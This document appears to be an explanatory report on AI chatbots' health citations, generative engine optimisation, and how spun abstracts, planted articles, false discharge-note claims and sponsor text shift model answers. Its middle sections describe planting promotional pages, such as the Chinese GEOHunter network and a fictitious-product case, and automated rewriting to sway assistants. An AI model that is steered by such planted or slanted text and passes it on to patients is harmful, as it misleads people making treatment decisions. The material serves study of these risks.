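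Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences at Simon Fraser University in Canada, led the first large count of such links, published in the BMJ journal *Connections Digital Health & AI*. According to SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), the researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran a total of 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto and received 5,025 links.

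For-profit businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links in the chatbots' answers, or about two of the roughly nine links in each answer. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9%, community organisations for 9.7%, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%, about a sixth of the sellers' share. Clinics' pages are also poor evidence. According to the paper, clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments exaggerate how well they work, play down safety concerns and borrow scientific language to seem legitimate.

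The chatbots differed enormously:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini (Google) | 28% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4% |
| Grok (xAI) | 0.8% |

This difference between chatbots may be the most useful result. Claude and Grok answered questions on the same subject with hardly any links to sellers, so the web evidently contains enough other material for developers to avoid most of the clinics. However, having few links to sellers doesn't guarantee good sources, since a chatbot that cited only anonymous blogs would also score close to zero.

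Among the for-profit links, 17.3% (about 200) led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions mentioned, rather than stem cells. Snyder and colleagues believe that these clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. A clinic might also write such a page because parents keep asking about stem cells, perhaps even to discourage their use.

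The audit counted links, and a chatbot can link to a clinic while warning people about it. Snyder's impression, however, was of information "presented as a sort of ground truth" with a small link to a source that looks reputable. Snyder and colleagues also chose conditions that stem cell businesses target, an unusually commercial topic, so 23.4% would be a bad estimate for health questions in general.

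### Ordinary health questions

Institutions receive a much larger share of citations on everyday health topics. For *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 100 questions from a collection of common health searches and put them to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on one day in January 2026. Of the 615 sources it cited, 75.7% came from established institutions, a group that includes hospitals, government agencies, professional associations, journals, news media and Wikipedia. The Mayo Clinic, the Cleveland Clinic and Wikipedia together received about 30% of all citations.

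Manufacturers' websites received seven of the 615 citations, or about 1%. The sites of Vicks, Benadryl, Tylenol, Listerine, Eucerin, Colgate-Palmolive and the drug maker Merck were each cited once, and most of these are brands that people can buy without a prescription. Prescription drugs' own websites therefore seem to be a minor source for ChatGPT's answers to common questions about symptoms and conditions. The result might differ for questions that name a drug.

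ChatGPT cited 69 small practices, including dentists, dermatologists and foot clinics, a total of 73 times (11.9% of citations). Together they received almost as many citations as commercial health publishers and brands (12.4%), a category dominated by Healthline, WebMD and Medical News Today. No single practice had much influence, but each gains if the reader books an appointment.

The mental health audit by Nguyen and colleagues found a more even mixture of sources. Annotators asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 20 questions in English and recorded nearly 11,000 citations. Government and commercial health sources each accounted for 22.6% of citations, and academic sources for 21.6%. Adding "List your Sources" to the question changed no category's share by more than 2.1 percentage points. Jacques and colleagues also asked for links, and this result makes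 it less likely that doing so gave them a cleaner set of sources.

Google's AI Overviews seem somewhat more commercial than the search results beneath them. Google designed its ordinary ranking to favour credible health sources, but Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five results. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on government and academic health services. The pages they cited were slightly less likely to disclose funding, sponsorship and advertising. The differences in page quality were small, though, and WebMD earns money from advertising around its articles rather than from selling the treatments they describe.

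### Why the counts differ

Dietary supplements show what can happen when a topic has little independent coverage. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot in Japanese whether 30 popular supplements worked against six conditions. Blogs and other unregulated medical websites made up 61.4% of its 3,081 citations, manufacturers' sites 7.8%, and government sites less than 5%. Copilot called the supplement effective in about 40% of its answers, but physicians who reviewed the evidence judged only three of the 180 combinations of supplement and condition effective. The data date from 2023, so they are better evidence about the topic than about today's Copilot.

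Placing the audits side by side shows how much depends on what the researchers counted:

| Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cells for three conditions | Businesses selling treatments | 23.4% |
| 100 common health questions | Commercial publishers, online services and brands | 12.4% |
| The same 100 questions | Small practices and similar businesses | 11.9% |
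| 20 mental health questions | Commercial publishers, telehealth, drug makers, private hospitals and private practices | 22.6% |
| 30 supplements, in Japanese | Manufacturers | 7.8% |

The figure is just under a quarter in all three audits if the two rows for the common questions are added together, but the audits measured different things. A link to Healthline counts as commercial in the mental health audit but wouldn't count as a treatment seller in the stem cell audit. Counting only the practices, product brands and companies selling care on the list that Jacques and colleagues published gives roughly 14%. By that rough measure, ChatGPT linked to sellers considerably less often on ordinary questions than on stem cells.

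Researchers have classified the same website differently. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* calls Copilot's sources on cancer pills predominantly reliable because drugs.com and the Mayo Clinic supplied 40.2% of them, while Nguyen and colleagues classify drugs.com as commercial. Both can be right, since a company can publish reliable drug information and still earn money from its readers. Liu and colleagues counted manufacturers' websites as "verified", so an answer about a supplement could cite only the company selling it and still have all its sources count as verified.

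EMARKETER's *AI chatbots answer health queries* reports that Outcomes Rocket, a healthcare marketing agency, analysed 5,472 chatbot citations in August 2025 and found "health media" to be the most common source. The agency has an interest in persuading health companies that they need help with AI, and its "health media" category includes both the non-profit Mayo Clinic and the advertising-funded Healthline. The count can help identify sources to examine, but it doesn't measure how often patients receive promotional ones.

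The mix of sources varies by topic, even when the definition of a commercial source stays the same. In the mental health audit, academic sources made up 56.9% of citations on whether treatments work, and non-profit organisations made up 41.6% on crisis support. Medication questions had the largest commercial share (33.7%), mostly from sites such as drugs.com and GoodRx. Commercial sources are rare when a field has nothing to sell. *AI dialogues in cartilage repair* examined questions about growing cartilage in the laboratory, and 19 of ChatGPT's 20 sources were academic or governmental.

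Sources also differ between assistants, and between an assistant's public website and its API. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. For the same question, the two chatbots shared on average only 5.4% of the websites they used, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. One possible reason is that AI companies have licensing deals with different publishers. ChatGPT's public website and its API shared only 12.0% of their sources, even though the researchers sent the questions less than a second apart. Audits that use an API, such as Chen and Koudas's, may therefore miss what ordinary users see.

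The sources an assistant cites also change over time. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) cites research in which sources varied between repeated runs and after minor changes to the prompt's wording. Chen and Koudas found that the pattern of ChatGPT's citations in one fortnight shared 40% of its variation with the pattern two weeks later, but only 14% with the pattern ten weeks later. These percentages are unlikely to stay accurate for long.

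All the audits probably miss some promotional text because they classify sources mainly by publisher. A news story copied from a drug maker's press release counts as news, and a paid article on a social platform counts as social media. Identifying such pages as promotional requires knowing who wrote or paid for each one.

### Writing pages for assistants

Generative engine optimisation is the practice of writing or placing pages so that assistants cite them. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which is meant to raise a page in ordinary search results. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of the users who saw an AI summary clicked a source in it, while 15% clicked a result when there was no summary. If patients no longer visit a website, its owner has more reason to get the message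 into the answer itself.

Health organisations and providers are investing in these methods, according to Jacques and colleagues. Consultants commonly recommend adding frequently asked questions, summary boxes, author details, and structured data (labels that identify each part of a page for software). Commercial health sites already visibly try to look trustworthy. In the ChatGPT audit, 71.1% of the commercial pages stated that a medical professional had reviewed them, compared with 13.4% of the government pages. An assistant that gave weight to such statements would tend to favour the commercial pages.

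The standard advice may not work, however. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one across different websites, but not within the same website (−3.4%, which chance could explain). Popular websites use these blocks more often. Summary boxes, author details and structured data gave the same result. Only a close match to people's questions consistently helped, and it explained little of why an assistant cited one page on a site much more than another.

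Laboratory studies have been more encouraging for marketers. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked leading language models to explain which features of a page made them use it, turned the explanations into rules and rewrote pages to follow them. The rewritten pages had more influence on the generated answers. In online shopping, *E-GEO* (2025) compared 15 hand-written strategies with an automatic method that repeatedly improved its own rewriting instructions. The automatic method did much better and converged on a style that worked across products and assistants.

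But most laboratory tests don't measure the hardest part, which is whether a search would find the rewritten page. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that they usually give the model a fixed set of pages that already includes it. Given how much Chen and Koudas attribute to the search, a marketer who succeeds in the laboratory could easily fail on the web. One result in *E-GEO* is also reassuring for developers. When the researchers added an instruction to flag questionable content, blatant manipulation was penalized and the automatic method moved towards more honest prose.

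The best evidence of what marketers do at scale comes from China. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) bought two articles promoting a fictitious company and used the accounts that published them to trace a much larger network. The 1,985 accounts they analysed, on three platforms, had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. Health products accounted for 17% of the articles written for the network's smaller clients. Many of the articles answer a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, with a ranked list that puts the client first.

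These accounts pose as news outlets or experts, but few people follow them. The median account on the video platform Bilibili has nine followers. Such a small audience makes sense if the articles are meant mainly for software to find. Ranked lists made up 16% of the promotional articles on the network's main Bilibili accounts in 2024 and 57% in 2025.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the questions that the articles were written to answer. At least 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from accounts in the network. Counting every page that mentions the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages must be genuine coverage. Eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of their answers, compared with 68% for the leading brands in the same categories.

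These figures don't show how often the assistants would have named the clients anyway, since a company that pays for months of articles may also advertise elsewhere or sell a good product. Invented products avoid this problem because they have no existing reputation. In March 2026, a Chinese national television broadcast showed an optimisation service that, within days, got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind. This case and the hot dog champion are good evidence that planted pages can work when nobody else has written about the subject.

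A well-known prescription drug is harder to promote this way because planted articles would have to outrank the many pages that regulators, hospitals and journals have already published about it. Supplements, private clinics and new tests have much less independent coverage, so they seem more vulnerable. Assistants cite manufacturers' own websites only a small number of times, but that number understates how much a manufacturer would gain from favourable articles on other people's websites.

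### Assistants that search only their owner's pages

A company that runs its own assistant doesn't have to compete for a place in the results, because the assistant searches only a collection that the company has chosen. The software still ranks passages by how well they match the question. Ostro, Veeva's assistant for brand websites, works this way.

If Tavorel's website had such an assistant, a patient might ask it whether there is a cheaper drug. A search of the open web could bring up a pharmacist's page about the older drug, but on Tavorel's website the closest match is probably the page about help with the cost of Tavorel. The search would have worked correctly, and an assistant that answered faithfully from that page would tell the patient how to get a discount on the more expensive drug.

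A closed collection keeps out planted articles and pages promoting stem cell clinics or mayonnaise, and its owner doesn't have to be a seller. *Using AI to enhance healthcare resource management and allocation* describes Minerva, an assistant for social workers and families who need autism services in Alabama. Its developers first tested general chatbots on requests such as finding a local provider that accepts a particular insurance plan. They then built Minerva on OpenAI's GPT-4 and a structured database of providers. A clinic can't get into Minerva's answers by publishing a page about stem cells, but Minerva also leaves out any good clinic that its developers overlooked.

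A citation audit would help with Pfizer's Health Answers, which links to many outside publishers. It would reveal much less about an assistant like Ostro, because all of its links lead to the brand's approved material, and counting links doesn't show which alternatives the assistant left out.

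## What a model does with slanted passages it retrieves

In most experiments so far, language models' answers have largely followed the wording and choice of facts in the text they were given. A model could correct a slanted passage using what it learned about other drugs in training, just as a pharmacist reading Tavorel's website would still know about an older drug. Models do sometimes mention a drug that a website leaves out.

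### Why the emphasis carries over

A model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given everything in its prompt, including the retrieved passages. If a passage contains "lowers the risk of heart attack by 25%", the model is very likely to use that figure when describing the drug's benefit. It is much less likely to give the underlying heart attack rates, 4% without the drug and 3% with it, because they aren't in the prompt. The passages also affect which topics the answer covers. If they contain four sentences on benefits and none on alternatives, the answer is likely to have a similar balance.

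Developers usually strengthen this tendency on purpose to reduce hallucination. One research team's prompt told models to "use only the external knowledge present in the retrieved context" and to ignore anything they had learned before. A model that follows this prompt can shorten and reword the passage about Tavorel, but it can't add any mention of the older drug.

Recent models follow supplied text closely even when it contradicts the facts. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) reversed the main result in the abstracts of 250 cancer trials, changing as little else as possible. They then asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each trial had met its main goal. The answers matched the altered text 96% to 99% of the time. Adding the real paper's identifier, which might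 have prompted the models to draw on what they had learned about the trial, lowered this only to between 95% and 99%.

The question was about the supplied text, so it was right to follow it. This is usually right for patients too, for example when a guideline changed last month and the model's training data is a year old. But the same behavior can lead a model to repeat claims from a brand website that contradict what it learned in training.

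### Passages cut from their pages

Retrieval software often cuts each page into passages, typically of a few hundred words, and ranks each passage separately by how well it matches the question. It can therefore retrieve a claim without the warning that the publisher placed further down the page.

Suppose Tavorel's website has a page that the software cuts into three:

| Position | Text |
|---|---|
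| Top | Tavorel lowers the risk of heart attack by 25%. Adults in a five-year trial took one tablet a day. |
| Middle | Many people pay less than they expect for Tavorel. See if you qualify for a savings card. |
| Bottom | Important safety information: this medicine can cause serious bleeding. In a clinical study, 2% of treated patients had a serious bleed, compared with 1% of untreated patients. |

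A patient asks, "Does Tavorel prevent heart attacks?" The top passage matches best because it contains both the drug's name and "heart attack", while the bottom passage contains neither. If the software supplies only the best match, the model receives the benefit and nothing about bleeding. Its answer would be one-sided even though a regulator might find the whole page balanced. The page gives the risk in numbers, which many real drug websites don't do for patients.

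Supplying more passages, or the whole page, reduces this problem. It is hard to say how often the problem occurs on real drug websites, because the closest measurements come from other kinds of text. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) used the same 250 cancer trials, but gave OpenAI's models different parts of each abstract. The best model, o1, misclassified ten of the 104 unsuccessful trials as successful when given only the conclusions, but classified those ten correctly when given the whole abstract.

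Six of those ten conclusions did not mention the trial's main result. Another reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed the main result with secondary ones without saying which was which. The remaining two correctly named the better treatment and would not have misled anyone who had read the lines above them, but o1 apparently mistook the comparison treatment for the new one. The rate of about one in ten is specific to this task, in which the missing information was only a few sentences away. A drug website may put its safety information several screens below the claim.

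Assistants can also lose context when the page they retrieve is balanced. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, asked Google's AI Overviews and the search assistant Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. Of all the pages cited for either question, on average only 16% for Google and 31% for Perplexity were cited for both. When an assistant cited the same page for both questions, it drew on very different parts of it.

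One answer about double mastectomy said that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer coming back. The source said that, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations, the operation is no better at preventing this than less invasive surgery. The answer's statement was accurate, but a frightened patient could easily take it as a reason to have the larger operation.

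This loss of context doesn't always help the seller. When Wong and colleagues asked about the procedures' complications, only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave figures for how often they occur. Few mentioned the procedure's benefits (6% and 10%), even when the sources stressed them. The slant of the answers depended on what the question asked about. Someone who has just seen an advertisement may be more likely to ask what the drug does than to ask about its side effects, and would then get the favourable part of the page. Wong and colleagues also saw answers about whether a medicine works that cited paid advertisements without saying they were advertisements, but they didn't count these.

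### Thirty trials, with and without spin

A model can also receive a complete text whose wording is slanted. The most direct test of how models handle such wording is *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which examined spin in medical trial abstracts.

Yun and colleagues tested 22 language models using the abstracts and questions from an earlier experiment on people. In 2014, Boutron and colleagues selected 30 cancer-trial abstracts that overstated the treatment's benefit, although the treatment had shown no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, kept its length within 25 words of the original, and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A". They then asked cancer clinicians and researchers to rate the trials.

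One trial tested whether an extra technique helped doctors find precancerous changes during colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. The spun abstract emphasised women with mildly abnormal screening results. Doctors found such changes in 14.4% of these women with the extra technique and 11.4% without it. The abstract called the increase clinically meaningful. The neutral version gave the result for all the women, which was 21.8% with the technique and 19.9% without it. Chance could explain that difference, and the neutral version concluded that the technique added nothing. On a scale from 0 to 10, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini rated the likely benefit to patients at 7 after reading the spun version and 3 after reading the neutral one.

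Across 22 models and 30 pairs of abstracts, the spun version raised the models' benefit ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for human experts. Every model's ratings shifted more than the experts' did. The experts seem to have been suspicious of the spun abstracts, since they rated those trials as less rigorous (by 0.59 points) and less important (by 0.38).

Spin shifted the models' ratings even though many of them could recognise it. When Yun and colleagues asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o Mini 85%, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract. Models with extra biomedical training averaged 63%, no better than general ones. Even the six models that were best at detecting spin, all above 80%, were generally more affected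 by it than the experts were when the task was to rate the treatments and the question didn't mention spin.

The comparison shows that these models' judgements depended much more than the experts' on how the abstract presented the trial. Copywriters control that presentation when they promote a drug. The gap of 3.38 doesn't mean that the models were nearly five times as wrong as the experts, because the paired abstracts differed in substance as well as tone. The neutral versions often included a disappointing result that the spun ones had left out, and a sensible reader should respond to that. A model that rated the neutral versions very low would also have a large gap, even if it rated the spun versions reasonably.

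Models also carried spin into plain-language summaries. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts for a ten-year-old, then used three models to rate the treatments from these summaries. The three models rated the benefit 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract rather than a neutral one. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised a spun abstract about leukaemia by reporting similar survival in both groups, but added that the treatment was "a good thing for survival". Its summary of the neutral version said the treatment was no better than the regular medicine.

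No patients read the summaries, and the models that rated them were susceptible to spin. It is also unclear whether simplifying an abstract made the spin worse or just preserved it. But a patient is far more likely to read such a summary than the abstract, and the summary omits many of the figures that might make a careful reader doubt the conclusion.

### What prompting changed

Yun and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect by changing the prompt. They told the models what spin is and that abstracts containing it deserve more scepticism. In some prompts, they also said whether the abstract contained spin, using either the correct answer or the model's own earlier judgement. In another, they asked the model to judge whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same response.

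They repeated the experiments on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Other researchers had identified the spin in these abstracts, but GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions.

| Prompt | Average gap, 30 cancer pairs | Average gap, 150 partly synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it, given the model's own judgement about spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
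| Rate it, given the correct answer about spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin, then rate it | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than in the cancer set |
| Human experts | 0.71 | Not tested |

The fall from 3.38 to 1.14 is impressive for a change that requires no new training. With this prompt, GPT-4o Mini rated the colposcopy technique at 4 and 2 instead of 7 and 3. Giving the model the correct answer is less practical because someone must check the abstract first.

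On the larger set, average detection fell to 60%, and telling the models their own verdicts didn't help. The gap between the spun and neutral versions was also smaller to begin with. Spin may have less effect outside cancer research, or GPT-4o may have left some of it in the supposedly neutral versions, which would make the pairs more alike and detection harder. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, an operator who added this instruction to a health assistant couldn't count on it to remove two thirds of the effect.

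### Whether newer models do better

The 22 models date from 2023 and 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to what a patient would get from a leading assistant now. Research on spin has been slow to test newer models. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, October 2026) used four small open models from the same period. It also covered only one part of the problem, deciding whether a trial's reported outcome matched its planned one. Three models voting together were right 90% of the time, though older software trained specifically for the task did better on the study's main measure. About one in ten of the models' explanations for their decisions contained hallucinations.

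The test by Windisch and colleagues used much newer models, but its altered abstracts stated a false result outright. A spun abstract usually contains the true result somewhere, and the model has to give it enough weight. The newer models were 96% to 97% accurate on unaltered abstracts, which suggests they can usually find the main result when asked for it. We can't infer from this how they would rate the treatment for a patient who asked whether it was any good.

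Some evidence suggests that retrieved passages can make even stronger models less accurate. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, found that ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. They suggest that a strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so the passages add little and the irrelevant ones can mislead it. In one example, the older GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined whether it was safe.

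It is reasonable to expect current models to resist spin better than 2024 models, since the best of those could already detect it well. Rerunning Yun and colleagues' ratings would test this with only 60 abstracts and five questions.

### Scientific articles that promote a treatment

Spun abstracts test how a model judges one document. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval from a collection of 1,117 conflicting academic articles about COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine combined with the antibiotic azithromycin, and others kept to accepted scientific standards.

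The researchers sorted the articles by the kind of argument they made, using statistics on which words occur together, and chose six contrasting groups. They wrote 36 questions and had four models answer each one five times, with and without passages from the matching group. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Software then scored how closely the answers matched the group's articles in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

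| What the articles in the group do | Similarity without passages | Similarity with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Compare treatments to argue that questionable drugs work | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Use statistics to suggest that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin saves lives | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Discuss the pandemic's effect on mental health | 0.73 | 0.83 |
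| Follow standards of research ethics and publishing | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Encourage researchers to share and discuss data | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The answers moved towards all three groups of articles that promoted questionable drugs. The group that used statistics to support the drugs influenced the answers at least as much as the group that endorsed them more directly. These articles looked like ordinary research, and many probably came up in ordinary literature searches, so a marketing page that reads like a journal article could presumably influence an answer in the same way.

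Similarity is a crude measure of influence, however. An answer that described the articles' claims and then rejected them would also share much of their meaning, and a model that receives passages about mental health will write more about mental health. Salari and colleagues didn't report how many answers changed from advising against a drug to recommending it, which is what a patient would care about. The experiment is better evidence that retrieved arguments affect what an answer discusses than that they change what it recommends.

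### False claims in a doctor's letter

In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, published online in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues studied the effect of where a claim appears. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. Doctors added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, the summaries patients take home. The researchers also collected 140 false health claims from social media and wrote short fictional cases containing false information. They asked the models to identify anything medically incorrect or made up.

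Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with a neutrally worded prompt, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the tests with discharge notes but only 8.9% of those with Reddit posts. In one note, the false advice was to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

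The difference between 46.1% and 8.9% doesn't quite prove that, because the claims were different too. The Reddit myths included inserting garlic into the rectum, which many websites have presumably debunked. Advice to drink cold milk is a much subtler mistake, and it was hidden in a long, otherwise genuine document. The short fictional cases also fit the theory poorly, because the models accepted few of the false claims in them even though doctors had checked that the cases were realistic.

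Experiments that keep the false claim the same and change the prompt around it give better evidence about style. Models accepted the claim more often when the prompt said that "a senior clinician with extensive experience" had confirmed it, or when the prompt warned of serious consequences if people ignored it. But saying that many people supported the claim reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. So a drug company's page that quotes a professor of cardiology may persuade an assistant more than one that cites a million satisfied users.

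Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with over 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that medically trained models consistently did worse than general ones. A company that chooses a small medical model for its patient assistant, perhaps to keep costs down or data private, could be choosing one of the models more likely to accept false claims.

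### How much of this applies to marketing copy

None of these experiments used text from a drug's brand website. Spun abstracts are the closest substitute, since they also select and emphasise true facts in favour of a treatment. The false claims are a weaker substitute, because outright falsehoods seem to be rare in prescription drug advertising, at least on American television.

The finding most likely to carry over is that a favourable selection of facts produces a more favourable output. This effect appeared in both ratings and summaries, and it doesn't seem specific to journal abstracts. The gap between detecting slant and allowing for it probably carries over too. An assistant might correctly identify a page as advertising if the patient asked, but otherwise treat it like any other source.

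The size of the effect in the main spin experiment can't carry over to brand pages for approved drugs, because all the trials in that experiment had failed to show a significant benefit on their main outcomes, whereas an approved drug has usually shown some benefit in a trial. A high rating for an approved drug may be partly deserved, and the model is more likely to be wrong about how large the benefit is or whether another drug would work as well. Yun and colleagues also hid the treatments' names. A real brand page names its drug, so the model may draw on what it learned in training, which could make its answer better or worse.

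Prompting a model to look for spin may work less well on marketing copy than it did on abstracts. An abstract often contains evidence against its own conclusion, such as a main result that wasn't statistically significant, and a model can detect the mismatch. The copywriter's passage about Tavorel has no such mismatch, because the 25% reduction, the five-year trial and the 98% without serious bleeding are consistent with one another. To find the slant, the model would have to check what happened to the untreated group and what other drugs exist.

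Obvious salesmanship could make a model more cautious, as it does many people. The low acceptance of Reddit claims is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If models do discount a promotional tone, they would be more likely to accept sober copy with percentages and references. Many drug companies already write this way for health professionals, and their reviewers require references for the claims.

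### When the model supplies what the source leaves out

Kim and colleagues measured how often models supply facts that are missing from the passages they retrieve. Eighteen medical experts examined answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of an American medical licensing exam. Each question had a list of facts essential to a good answer. The retrieved passages contained only 40.7% of these facts, so the researchers could compare how often the models included a fact with and without retrieval, both when the passages contained it and when they didn't.

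| Where the essential fact was | GPT-4o, without and with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| In a passage the model cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| In a passage it received but didn't cite | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| In none of the passages | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The bottom row, which covers facts that no passage contained, matters most for promotional sources. GPT-4o still included more than half of these facts, and retrieval made it omit very few that it would otherwise have given. Meta's much smaller Llama model omitted about one in six of those it would have given without retrieval. A capable model can therefore fill many gaps in its sources, at least when the prompt allows it.

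These gaps came mostly from failed searches. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the software retrieved passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and the Llama model used them in its answer. A page about Tavorel's benefits is relevant and seems to answer the patient's question completely, so a model may be less likely to add anything to it. The figures could therefore be worse for promotional text.

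The prompt also affects the answer. In an example from the COVID-19 study, Gemini 2.0 received no passages and correctly answered that trials had not shown a benefit from hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin. It also mentioned the risk of abnormal heart rhythms and the World Health Organization's position. The model had evidently learned the right answer, but when the researchers described the stance of the articles promoting the drugs and told it to reflect that stance, it wrote that the combination had "shown promise", still without receiving any passages.

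Models are also less able to correct slanted claims about new drugs. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which language models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs, which is to be expected when little about them was available during training. The manufacturer's material may then be most of the information the assistant has. If Tavorel came out last month, a model could have plenty of information about the older drug but none about how the two compare. It could still tell the patient that the older drug exists and suggest asking a doctor about both, unless the operator had instructed it to answer only from Tavorel's website.

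## Advertisements and sponsor instructions beside the question

An operator can influence an assistant's answer by adding paid text around the question, without choosing the assistant's sources. Suppose Tavorel's maker pays the company that runs a general assistant. The maker might buy a labelled box below the answer, which the patient sees but the model doesn't receive. It might instead buy an advertisement in the prompt, which the model receives with the patient's question, or a sponsor instruction such as "recommend Tavorel where appropriate".

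An advertisement in the prompt is much like a promotional passage that the assistant has retrieved, since both supply favourable facts about one drug without instructing the model to do anything with them. A sponsor instruction tells the model what to do and needn't contain any facts. If the assistant recommends Tavorel, the patient can't tell from the recommendation whether an advertisement, an instruction or the medical evidence produced it.

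### Where advertising appears now

Since February, OpenAI has extended its test of advertisements in ChatGPT from the United States to other countries. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements may appear below answers for adults on the Free and Go plans, while the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans have none. People on the Free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept a lower message limit.

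Advertisers on ChatGPT supply "context hints" describing conversations where their product might be relevant, then bid in an auction that also takes relevance into account, according to OpenAI's guide *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. They can't choose the exact conversations in which their ads appear. OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click, which is presumably small compared with the revenue from a treatment that a patient may take for years.

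OpenAI has loosened its rules on health since the test began. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it originally excluded advertisements near "health, mental health or politics". The current rule excludes them near *personal* health conversations. The marketing agency TechWyse, in *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*, reports that OpenAI stopped automatically excluding all medical advice in April 2026. Under the current rule, a patient who describes chest pain should see no advertisement, but it is less clear whether someone would see one after asking how two migraine drugs differ without mentioning a migraine of their own.

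OpenAI has separate rules about who may advertise. A June 2026 version of its *Ad policies* allowed limited healthcare advertising with OpenAI's prior approval. By August, according to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI was opening specific health categories to approval one at a time. Approved health companies still can't advertise beside personal health conversations, but their advertisements might appear under a question about recipes or travel.

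Google has shown advertisements in AI Overviews on desktop computers since May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). It also shows them in AI Mode, its conversational search. An analysis of 50,032 commercial search terms, collected on 30 June and described by Search Engine Journal, found 91 AI Mode advertisements from 36 advertisers in healthcare, the smallest of its 20 subject areas. The analysts chose terms that trigger advertisements in Google, so the count can't show how often patients see them. Google's *Restricted drug terms in personalized advertising* classes information about prescription drugs as sensitive when advertisers target people by their interests. This rule covers whom advertisers may target and isn't specific to AI answers.

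OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers because they run on separate systems from the chat model. However, the answers can influence which advertisements appear, because OpenAI may use the current conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, to choose them. An answer that mentions a type of product could therefore lead to an advertisement for one brand of it.

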